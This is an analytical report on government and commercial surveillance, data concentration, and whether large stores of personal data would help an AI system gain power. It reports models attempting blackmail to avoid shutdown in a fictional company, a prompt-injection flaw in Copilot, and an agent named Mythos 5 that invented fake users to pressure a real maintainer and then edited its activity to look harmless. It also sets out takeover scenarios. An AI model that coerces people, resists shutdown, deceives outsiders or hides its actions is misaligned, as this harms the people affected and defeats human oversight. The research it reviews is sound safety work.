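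The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) disclosed that its agents had run 341 searches in Webloc, a tool that tracks phones through advertising data, according to Sen. Ron Wyden's office (2026), in *Wyden, Cloud Secure Major Privacy Victory*. Of these, 222 were tied to active case numbers, 64 related to violent crime and 55 were for training and demonstrations. In one case, agents looked for phones near a defence contractor's offices at the time of an arson. The prosecutor and the judge were uncomfortable with the data, so the agents got a court order for phone-tower records instead. The ATF cancelled the contract in June 2026. Wyden opposes government purchases of such data, and his office chose which case to describe, but the arson case suggests that the purchased data were sometimes convenient but not necessary.

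Immigration agents buy or search records including phone locations, insurance claims, medical bills and airline bookings, according to the Cato Institute's *The Federal Government Has a New Plan to Access Your Private Data*. An August letter from EPIC (2026) cites a report that ICE plans a $125 million deal with Thomson Reuters, whose products include a database for looking people up.

### Joining the government's own records

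The US government also holds enormous amounts of data it never had to buy. The tax service has people's incomes and addresses, the health department has their medical claims, and the Social Security Administration has their birth details and often their citizenship. For decades, privacy laws and incompatible computers kept most of these records apart. In March 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing them, with the stated aim of finding waste and fraud.

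Courts have allowed some of this and stopped some of it. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team that Elon Musk had led, see Social Security records while a lawsuit continued. In January 2026 the Justice Department acknowledged that team members had shared Social Security data through an outside server that the Social Security Administration had not approved.

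Tax records have stronger legal protection. In 2025 ICE asked the tax service for the addresses of about 1.28 million people and received about 47,000. A federal judge in Washington halted the sharing that November. In February 2026 she found that the tax service had broken the law more than 42,000 times, because ICE had not supplied the address details the law requires before the tax service can confirm a match. That same month, in a separate case, an appeals court declined to block the underlying agreement. Another judge barred immigration officials from using 20 states' data from Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. In December 2025 that judge let them have addresses and other basic details, but not medical records.

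ICE has also paid for software to bring such records together. In April 2025 it gave the data company Palantir a $30 million contract for a system called ImmigrationOS. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media reported on another Palantir tool that puts possible deportation targets on a map, opens a file on each one and scores how likely the person is to be at the listed address. This is close to the sequence of access, inference and coercion that an AI actor would need, and the government can carry out every step lawfully.

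It is hard to tell how many arrests result from the software. ICE arrests rose steeply in 2025, but the agency also got new orders, far more money and help from other police forces. The tax request matched fewer than 4 per cent of the people on ICE's list, so linking two huge databases can yield much less than their size suggests.

Linking records can also spread old mistakes. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security connected its immigration-status checker to Social Security data so that states could look for noncitizens on their voter rolls. Texas used it to check more than 18 million voters and announced that it had found 2,724 "potential noncitizens". County officials soon found citizens among them, including some who had become citizens after Social Security last updated their files.

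### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Purchased data were central to a public break between the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, and the AI company Anthropic. The department had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In January 2026 it asked for the right to use them for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

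In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), explained that a promise to obey the law did not satisfy him because the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations. He argued that AI could automatically assemble these records into a picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up. The New York Times reported that Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency use Claude on material collected under the main foreign-intelligence surveillance law, but not to analyze bulk commercial data on Americans (cited by Bang and Gallagher, in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance*).

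The Pentagon replied that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which its spokesman called illegal, and that a supplier should not decide what the armed forces may do. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeal, argues that a vendor able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) reports that Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, also thought it unlikely that the Pentagon wanted Claude for mass surveillance, given the restrictions in American law.

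Whether the spokesman was right depends on what "mass surveillance" means. If it includes using a model to sort through purchased location data for a whole city, then some mass surveillance is probably legal, and he was wrong. Under a narrower definition, his assurance doesn't rule out that use. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break, and said days later that it had added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with purchased data. This suggests the two sides disagreed less about the principle than about who would interpret and enforce it.

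In late February, Trump ordered the whole federal government to stop working with Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). In March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply-chain risk". According to an appeals court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026), Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses prompted this. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor.

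Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in March (*Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*), and in August she held that the supply chain risk designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). The appeals court in Washington upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge argued that the law does not treat a contractor's open enforcement of restrictions as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

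Lin's ruling remained in effect, but so did the designation under the second law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

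The lawsuits are about how the government treated a supplier, so a final win for either side would not settle whether the Pentagon may use AI to analyse bought data on Americans. ACLU and CDT (2026) raised the surveillance question in a brief supporting Anthropic. The brief described how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect and the dangers of applying AI to it. A company's refusal can protect people only if the government has no good substitute. Open-weight models did about as well as the leading ones in Wen and Li's tests, so an agency could probably do such analysis without Anthropic.

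### Does surveillance suppress unrest?

The best-known study of AI and political control is *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They collected 9,267 reports of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts. Local governments bought more facial recognition and high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area.

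It was harder to establish whether the purchases reduced protest. Officials buy the technology where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make surveillance look as if it caused protests. The researchers therefore compared how cities responded to weather that makes protests more likely, since police can't control the weather. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a run of dry days brings ten extra protests to cities with little facial recognition but only six to similar cities with a lot of it. This difference would be evidence that the technology, or something that comes with it, discourages protest. The researchers found a difference in this direction.

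The researchers acknowledge that they could not estimate the effect directly. Although the weather is random, cities do not buy facial recognition at random, and a city that buys it after a riot may also hire more police or pay off the people with grievances. The unrest data come from news reports, so a city that became better at censorship would appear calmer. The study is decent evidence that officials believe in the technology and moderate evidence that it works.

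*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), by the political scientist Xu Xu, examines the kind of repression that surveillance makes possible. A dictator who cannot tell loyal citizens from secret opponents has to keep everyone reasonably content, for example by providing schools and clinics. If surveillance reveals the opponents, jailing them may be cheaper than keeping everyone content. Xu compared changes in Chinese counties that introduced digital surveillance systems with changes in counties that had not yet done so. In the counties that introduced the systems, arrests of political activists and spending on public security went up, and the provision of public goods went down.

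This design removes fixed differences between counties, but it cannot rule out that a county adopted the system just as its politics was getting harsher. Evidence from Syria points the same way. Anita Gohdes (2020) found that the government's killings during the civil war were more targeted where people had internet access, and more indiscriminate where the government had restricted it. She attributes this to what officials learned by monitoring people online, though access also varied with who controlled the territory.

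In Xinjiang, in western China, police used a system that combined checkpoint records, phone data and personal files to flag people for investigation. Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from one prefecture and concluded in 2020 that the system had flagged the vast majority for lawful behaviour, such as studying the Quran or travelling. The system clearly helped officials choose whom to lock up, but its flags would have been far less dangerous if Xinjiang had had independent courts and no camps.

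### Do government data help AI companies?

Surveillance contracts can also strengthen the companies that win them. *AI-tocracy* reports that firms that won facial-recognition contracts produced about 49 per cent more software in the following two years. The increase could simply reflect the contract money, or the government's skill in choosing firms that were about to grow.

*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), a companion study by Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, separated the effect of government data from the effect of contract money. It compared firms that won contracts from police forces with many surveillance cameras to firms whose police customers had few. Both groups gained a government customer, but the first gained access to much more video and went on to release substantially more commercial software. Police forces with many cameras may also have set harder technical problems,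 and firms could have learned from these even without the data. Still, the comparison makes it likely that government data gave these firms an advantage in commercial markets. The benefit could be much smaller for language models, because the study covers facial recognition, where police video is almost exactly the training data a firm needs.

### When watching was not enough

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and 190,000 informants in 1989, together roughly one for every 60 residents, yet the government collapsed. The Stasi kept paper files and had no language model to analyze them, so its failure is weak evidence of how well modern systems find people. But when about 70,000 opponents marched through Leipzig on 9 October, the leadership's problem was deciding whether to shoot them rather than finding them, and it could not count on Soviet troops.

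China's government had far better surveillance technology in November 2022, but its cameras did not prevent people in many cities from protesting against its covid restrictions, some of them holding up blank sheets of paper. Afterwards, police contacted people whose phones had been nearby and detained some of them. The government also dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, though the virus was already spreading too fast for them to work well. The protesters may therefore have got much of what they wanted even though the police could identify many of them.

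Surveillance probably works best against small groups. Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases in 2023 and found that facial recognition had played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. Police stopped some of them in the Moscow metro before they could reach a demonstration. A government that can stop protesters this early may never face a crowd as large as Leipzig's in 1989. The famous failures of surveillance could therefore give too hopeful a picture, because protests that never happened leave no record for historians to count.

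### The benefits for policing

Police say the same tools help them catch criminals, and sometimes they do. London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from live facial recognition in the year to September 2025, with ten false alerts from more than 3 million faces scanned, or roughly one arrest for every 3,000 faces. The force did not report how many of the people arrested it would have caught without the technology, so the figures don't show how much it helped.

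The evidence on ordinary cameras is better because researchers have compared places with and without them. Eric Piza and colleagues (2019) pooled 40 years of studies and found that crime fell by about 13 per cent where authorities installed cameras, relative to comparison areas. The reductions were clearest in car parks, and the cameras had no significant effect on violent crime. In a randomised trial in two Virginia police forces, Cynthia Lum and colleagues found that sending patrols with number-plate readers to high-crime areas did not reduce crime there. The readers may still help police solve crimes, which the trial was not designed to measure.

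Mistakes can be serious even if they are rare. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters for a theft he had not committed, after software matched his driving-licence photograph to a blurry image from a shop's camera. He spent about 30 hours in custody. The city later paid him $300,000 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a facial-recognition match alone.

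## Could an AI system reach data and services it does not own?

An AI system cannot demand records by law, as a government often can, so it would have to be given access, buy it or steal it. People already give AI assistants a great deal of access, so an AI system may not need to steal much.

### Access that users grant

By late 2025 ChatGPT could search a user's Gmail, calendar and Google Drive, and Microsoft's Copilot could draw on any email, file or chat that an employee had permission to open. Some assistants can also click through websites where the user is logged in. They normally ask before sending a message or buying something, though users can turn off some of these checks. Coding agents can run commands on a programmer's computer, often with all the programmer's permissions.

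To connect a mailbox to an AI assistant, the user signs in with her email company and approves a list of permissions, such as reading or sending messages. The email company then issues a token, a string of characters that gives the assistant the access she approved. The assistant never sees her password, and she can cancel the token at any time, but many tokens keep working for months if she forgets about them.

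Companies seldom publish how many people do this. Microsoft said in January 2026 that customers were paying for 15 million Copilot seats, compared with more than 450 million seats for its business software, or about one in thirty. The share has probably grown since. Employers make most of these decisions, and the people who write to their staff have no say at all. If one person in thirty had a connected assistant, and these people were spread evenly, someone who corresponds with 100 people would almost certainly be writing to at least one of them:

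1 − (29/30)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97

The same AI model may serve millions of users, but each conversation normally has access only to its own user's mail and other accounts. The company that runs the assistant is much better placed to reach everyone's mail, because it manages the connections for all users. To reach it, a misaligned model would have to break into the company's systems, or its copies in separate conversations would have to work together.

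Outsiders can also exploit access that a user meant only for the assistant. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot leak the recipient's data, even if she clicked on nothing. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. Two months later thieves stole tokens belonging to Drift, a sales chatbot, and used them to enter customer databases that its clients had connected to it. Google's security researchers said the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations.

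A service can refuse AI agents that its customers want to use. The Record reported in November 2026 that United Airlines, citing cyber threats, would block customers from using AI agents.

### Access for sale

Anyone with money and a plausible name can buy a lot of personal data from brokers. In 2023 a Duke University team led by Justin Sherman bought records on thousands of American military personnel, including home addresses and health conditions, for as little as 12 cents a person. The brokers did little to check who was buying.

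Companies and governments can clearly afford to buy the data. An AI system acting against its operators has no money of its own, so it would have to misuse a payment card they had given it, steal funds or persuade a person to buy the data. The purchase would also leave an invoice that the operators might read. These obstacles are real but modest for an agent whose job already includes buying things.

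### Stolen records

In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce, disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. In those records, applicants for security clearances had described their debts, drug use, mental health treatment and foreign contacts, all of which would be useful to a blackmailer. American officials blamed China, which denied involvement.

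No blackmail using those files has become public, though victims would have good reason to keep quiet. The files could also be useful without blackmail. The Washington Post reported that the CIA withdrew officers from the Beijing embassy as a precaution, because the stolen files covered State Department employees but not CIA employees. An embassy "diplomat" missing from them might be a spy.

The Salt Typhoon hackers, whom US officials link to the Chinese government, entered the networks of several US telephone companies. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied information about court-ordered surveillance, which was exposed through a system that gave police access to private communications.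 Newspapers reported that the targets included phones used by Donald Trump and JD Vance.

American agencies had more breaches in 2026, and almost all the public information about several of them comes from anonymous sources. The FBI cases below come from ABC News' *FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database* (2026) and Greig's *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center* (2026), which also describes the attack on the firearms bureau (ATF). The last case comes from Starks's *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (2026), where ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

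| Target in 2026 | Officially confirmed | Reported or alleged |
|---|---|---|
| FBI system with surveillance information, March | "Suspicious activities", under investigation | |
| ATF system with information on targets of investigations, August | A breach the ATF called a "major incident" | |
| FBI job site, September | An investigation into a hack | Theft of data on every FBI employee |
| FBI crime database, November | President Trump said he had been briefed and that it was "not good" | A break-in on 19 November, of unknown extent |
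| CIA and ODNI system for analysing open sources, November | Nothing on the record by 24 November | A breach that exposed some unclassified information |

The crime database holds criminal histories and records of fugitives and missing people, so a large theft from it would be serious, but nobody has publicly established that one took place. The CIA and ODNI system is unclassified but may still be sensitive. Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress told Starks that a thief who could see what analysts were searching for would learn a lot about American intelligence priorities.

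None of these reports attributes the break-ins to an AI system. They are good evidence that even agencies with strong reasons to protect their records can have them stolen, and an AI actor might buy or download records that human thieves have already taken.

### One large store or ten small ones

Splitting up a large store of records makes a catastrophic theft less likely but does not reduce the average loss. Suppose a single store holds records on a million people and has a 10 per cent chance each year of a breach that exposes them all. If the records are instead split equally among ten stores, each with its own independent 10 per cent chance, the average loss is still 100,000 people's records a year, but losing all million in the same year is far less likely.

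one store: 0.10 × 1,000,000 = 100,000 people

ten stores: 10 × 0.10 × 100,000 = 100,000 people

The expected loss is the same. The chance of losing everything falls from 10 per cent to 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, while the chance of losing something rises from 10 per cent to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent.

The one-in-ten-billion figure holds only if the stores are independent, and real stores often run the same software. Suppose thieves have a 5 per cent chance of finding a flaw that opens all ten stores, and each store has a further 5.3 per cent chance of a separate breach. Each store's total risk is then still about 10 per cent.

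| | One store | Ten independent stores | Ten stores with a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share of records lost | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of losing everything | 10% | 1 in 10 billion | About 5% |
| Chance of losing something | 10% | 65% | 45% |

The shared flaw makes total loss 500 million times more likely than it would be with independent stores. Similarly, in 2023, criminals used a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit to steal data from more than 2,700 organisations, according to the security firm Emsisoft. Storing their data separately did little to protect these organisations.

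The comparison changes if someone wants a file on one particular official. If only one of the ten small stores has the file, the chance that a breach exposes it is 10 per cent, the same as with a single large store. If ten brokers each hold a copy, the chance is 65 per cent. Splitting records up therefore protects people only if it doesn't also create more copies.

The equal 10 per cent risks are also an assumption. A large data store attracts more thieves, but its owner can usually afford better security. Cheap AI hacking could weaken the protection that small stores get from being too obscure to be worth attacking.

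### How well can AI systems break in?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy without deliberately adding any vulnerabilities. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took control of their target in every completed run, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. No model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April 2026.

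*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models started with a connection to the network but no account on it. AISI gave them a goal and no instructions on how to reach it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours and $429 per success.

The most important limit on the result is probably that the network had automatic protection but no active defenders, human or AI. A real security team would have had hours to notice the intruder and cut it off. A setup error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and AISI had switched off one of the network's usual protections. The models' own safeguards were off too, so the results do not reflect the versions available to the public, as *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) points out.

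Other features may have made the test harder than real life. Zero Energy had no careless employees or forgotten old machines, both of which help attackers break into real networks, and AISI thinks that bigger budgets or a human guide could improve the models' results. The test is strong evidence that AI can get through a carefully built, unmonitored network on its own, but much weaker evidence that it could steal a phone company's records while the company's security staff were on duty.

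### Blackmail in a fictional company

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), an Anthropic study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, tested what AI models would do with a secret they came across while working. The models managed email for a fictional company, usually with a goal such as promoting American competitiveness. A model could learn from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair.

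The researchers tested 16 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Nobody had told the models to threaten anyone. Explicit instructions against such behaviour made blackmail less common but did not stop it.

The situation was very artificial. The researchers put the affair and the shutdown together in a small set of emails and deliberately left the model few other ways to protect itself. They also said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. However, the models were probably not just responding to an obvious test. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was being tested, it attempted blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in only 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded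 that it was a test.

The experiment tested only one of the four steps from data to power: whether a model would attempt coercion. The researchers gave the models access to the emails, and the models needed almost no inference to discover the secret. Because the executive was fictional, the experiment could not show whether a real person would give in or call the police.

Anthropic reported in September 2025 that a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost never attempted blackmail in these scenarios. But it also recognised tests much more often than its predecessors, which may explain part of the improvement.

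### Extortion with a human in charge

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude helped with the break-ins, selected which data to take, read the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000, but Anthropic did not report how many victims paid.

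In this case, AI did much of the work of getting the data, finding what was valuable in it and pressuring the victims. A person chose to commit the crime and stood to collect the money. The case is therefore strong evidence that AI can help someone use stolen records as leverage, but it is not evidence that an AI system would decide to do so itself.

Three months later, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work. In September 2026 Anthropic published another report on AI-enabled attacks. According to CyberScoop's summary, the report found that AI lets small groups run state-level hacking campaigns.

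Anthropic can observe only its own customers, so these reports leave out criminals who run open-weight models on their own computers. The company also has some interest in showing how powerful its models are and how closely it watches for abuse.

### The fake accounts of July 2026

The clearest case of an AI model pressuring a real person without being told to comes from an AISI test in July 2026. AISI gave seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks. It let them use the internet, mainly to download tools, and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. In 10 of the 122 runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

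In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several fake users and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI had asked the models to hack, but not to deceive anyone. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the model to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The faulty prompt explains only part of the behaviour, because the model sometimes acted this way even when it had everything it needed.

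One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had created. Separate copies of a model can therefore cooperate to some extent without shared memory, although these copies were all working on the same task.

AISI later investigated whether Mythos 5 had mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the attack with simulated tools and edited the model's notes on its earlier work. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run with all 16, even though it usually said, when they asked it separately, that this would harm a real person. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked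 in 3 of 25 runs.

A simple mistake therefore seems a poor explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model finds excuses for an approach that would complete its task. The model often took a file of instructions for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such files.

Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack, possibly because it more often suspected it was being tested. However, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

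Claude models also broke into real companies' systems in four other tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models had instructions to hack, and the testers had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training, and found no other case as serious. Such incidents therefore seem very rare, although Anthropic relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged.

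Mythos 5 was trying to finish a task and showed no sign of seeking lasting power over the maintainer, but its methods would be useful to an AI system that did. AISI stopped the activity within about an hour of discovering it, but some of it had begun three days earlier. AISI had no monitor watching the test itself, so the alert came from general security software that detected unusual traffic. AISI (2026) says it has since improved its monitoring.

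## Would concentration help an AI system gain power against people's wishes?

Mythos 5 invented users to get its code into one software project, and a maintainer rejected it. People who worry about an AI takeover fear something far larger, in which a system, or a few people directing one, gains power over a whole society and nobody can remove them. They disagree about how this might happen, and personal data play a smaller part in most of their accounts than one might expect.

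### A sudden takeover

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how an AI system might take control of the world by outthinking everyone in it. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists the six skills he thought would matter most: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. A system could start with only one or two of these and use them to develop others. If it were very good at AI research, for example, it could build the social skills it lacked.

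Bostrom describes an AI takeover in four stages. First, researchers build a system that can help improve itself. The system then does most of the work of improving itself and becomes far more capable. Next, it makes a long-term plan while pretending to be friendly, and escapes its operators' control if it has to. Finally, it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the start so that nobody can oppose it.

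A large store of personal data would be most useful to an AI system before it acts openly, when the data could show which engineer is in debt or who has started asking questions. Bostrom calls a skill a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. A system with that level of skill at manipulation could probably manipulate people without their location histories. If his account is right, data concentration matters mainly to a system that has not reached that level.

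### Slower routes

An existential catastrophe kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause one. Under the "decisive" hypothesis, a single very capable system causes a sudden disaster, as in Bostrom's story. Under the "accumulative" hypothesis, many AI systems cause smaller problems that weaken society until a further shock brings about an irreversible collapse.

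Her example of the second is set in 2040, when even mirrors and fridges exchange data. Criminals break into these devices to steal identities, and link them into networks that can attack power stations. Personalised propaganda has made public debate almost impossible. Democracies have adopted the surveillance methods of authoritarian states, and people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments struggling with crises at home cannot organise a joint response.

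The attack that triggers the collapse in this scenario doesn't need personal data, although such data appear throughout the scenario. The fridges matter because attackers can hijack them, regardless of what the fridges have recorded about their owners. Surveillance and manipulation do harm earlier, by reducing the trust that people would need in a crisis. The scenario is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh does not estimate how likely it is.

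She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, so a local crisis can spread everywhere, as covid did. Covid is good evidence that shocks spread, but not that the world cannot recover from them. Some of the same connections helped scientists share the virus's genome and companies ship vaccines.

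*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) makes the more modest claim that AI was already a risk factor in 2022, partly because it changes the balance of power between governments, companies and citizens. A risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely without being one itself, as a war between great powers makes the use of nuclear weapons more likely. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. The two sides eventually reached an agreement.

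They also warn that AI surveillance raises the possibility of a repressive government that lasts indefinitely, however likely that is. This is hard to dispute but not very informative, because almost any useful technology raises the possibility of something terrible. A government deciding what to do about surveillance needs at least a rough idea of how likely that outcome is.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose power to AI even if no AI system seeks it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more and more of these roles, institutions can neglect people and still function. A firm that insists on human managers may lose to one that doesn't, so each step towards replacing people makes sense to whoever takes it, even if nobody wants the overall result.

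Surveillance plays a supporting role in gaining power against people's wishes. In Leipzig in 1989, East Germany's leaders needed soldiers and police willing to fire on 70,000 protesters. A government with automated surveillance and automated security forces would have less reason to worry that its soldiers and police might disobey.

### Power in human hands

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies the same idea to coups. Someone who wants to seize a country has always needed many helpers, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plan. AI systems could replace them. The head of a government or a company might make its AI workforce loyal to him personally, build hidden loyalties into systems that other institutions then adopt, or keep the best systems for strategy and hacking to himself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research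 organisation Forethought, likewise lists "human takeover" by whoever controls superintelligence as a danger separate from AI takeover. These scenarios require control of the AI systems but not records about the population, though such records would help the plotters find opponents.

Other critics think that talk of future takeovers distracts from the power companies already have. Privacy International's *Generative AI won't take over the world, surveillance capitalism already has* argued in June 2024 that consumer AI services cost so much to run that advertising would have to pay for them, which would give their makers a reason to track people. That was a good forecast, since Meta and OpenAI both began to combine AI chats with advertising within two years. Privacy International (2024) concludes that generative AI has no need to conquer the world because the companies that monopolise its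 development have already done so. This overstates the companies' power, since a judge has ordered one of them to share search data with its competitors.

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, call the concentration of wealth and power in AI companies the greatest existential risk facing society. They describe how local officials in Saline township, Michigan (population 3,000), voted against a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued and forced a settlement, and construction is going ahead. This shows real power, but it came from lawyers and money and didn't require personal data such as the officials' phone records. Schneier and Sanders also use "existential" loosely, since inequality and corporate money in politics are serious problems that a later government could reverse.

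Critics of AI companies suspect that the companies encourage talk of dangerous AI because it makes their products sound powerful. That may be true, but the report of what Mythos 5 did came from UK government testers, who have no product to sell. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* avoids the dispute by arguing that the industry's power is a problem whether or not the technology works well. That argument would still hold if AI progress stopped, whereas Bostrom's depends on further progress.

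### The argument in five premises

Most of these writers discuss AI and power in general. The narrower claim that data concentration would help an AI system gain power against people's wishes depends on five premises.

1. The system has aims that conflict with those of the people it affects.
2. It can reach large stores of personal data, or services that people depend on.
3. These give it more power than it could get without them.
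4. They do so because a few organisations hold the data or run the services, and not merely because so much data exists.
5. People do not stop it in time.

If personal data were useless to an AI system, or if it made no difference who held them, the system might still seize power, but data concentration wouldn't be the reason. Someone can therefore reject this argument and still be very worried about AI. People who think an AI takeover is absurd can also want to break up Google for other reasons.

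### Would the system have conflicting aims?

The traditional argument that an AI system's aims could conflict with people's is theoretical. As Kasirzadeh explains, Bostrom argued that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, and that most goals are easier to achieve if the system has more resources and isn't switched off. A system built to make paperclips might therefore resist its operators without any malice towards them.

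There is now some direct evidence too. Models blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced, and in AISI's test Mythos 5 deceived a real person to finish a task. In both cases, systems acted against the wishes of the people affected, but only for hours or days and for a narrow purpose. No public evidence shows an AI system seeking power over people for months or across separate tasks.

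That absence is only partly reassuring. Grey and Segerie describe the "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is capable enough to reveal different priorities. This possibility weakens good behaviour as evidence in a system's favour, but can't make it worthless. Researchers can learn more by comparing what models do when they believe a test scenario is real with what they do when they suspect it is a test. In the blackmail study, that comparison made Claude Opus 4 look worse.

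There is evidence that AI systems sometimes act against people's wishes, which is a weak form of the premise. There is also a theoretical argument that they could have lasting ambitions, but no case has been observed.

### Could it get the data, and would it need them?

The access premise has the best evidence of the five. Users give assistants access to their mailboxes, data brokers sell to almost anyone, and AI models have broken through a carefully built network that nobody was actively defending. But there is a large gap in the evidence, because no AI system is known to have taken a whole population's records from a defended company on its own initiative.

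It is much less clear how much the records would add. The right measure is the difference between the system's chance of success with and without them. The numbers below are invented.

| Capability of the system | Chance without the data | Chance with the data | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| Middling | 20% | 40% | 20 |
| Overwhelming | 98% | 99% | 1 |

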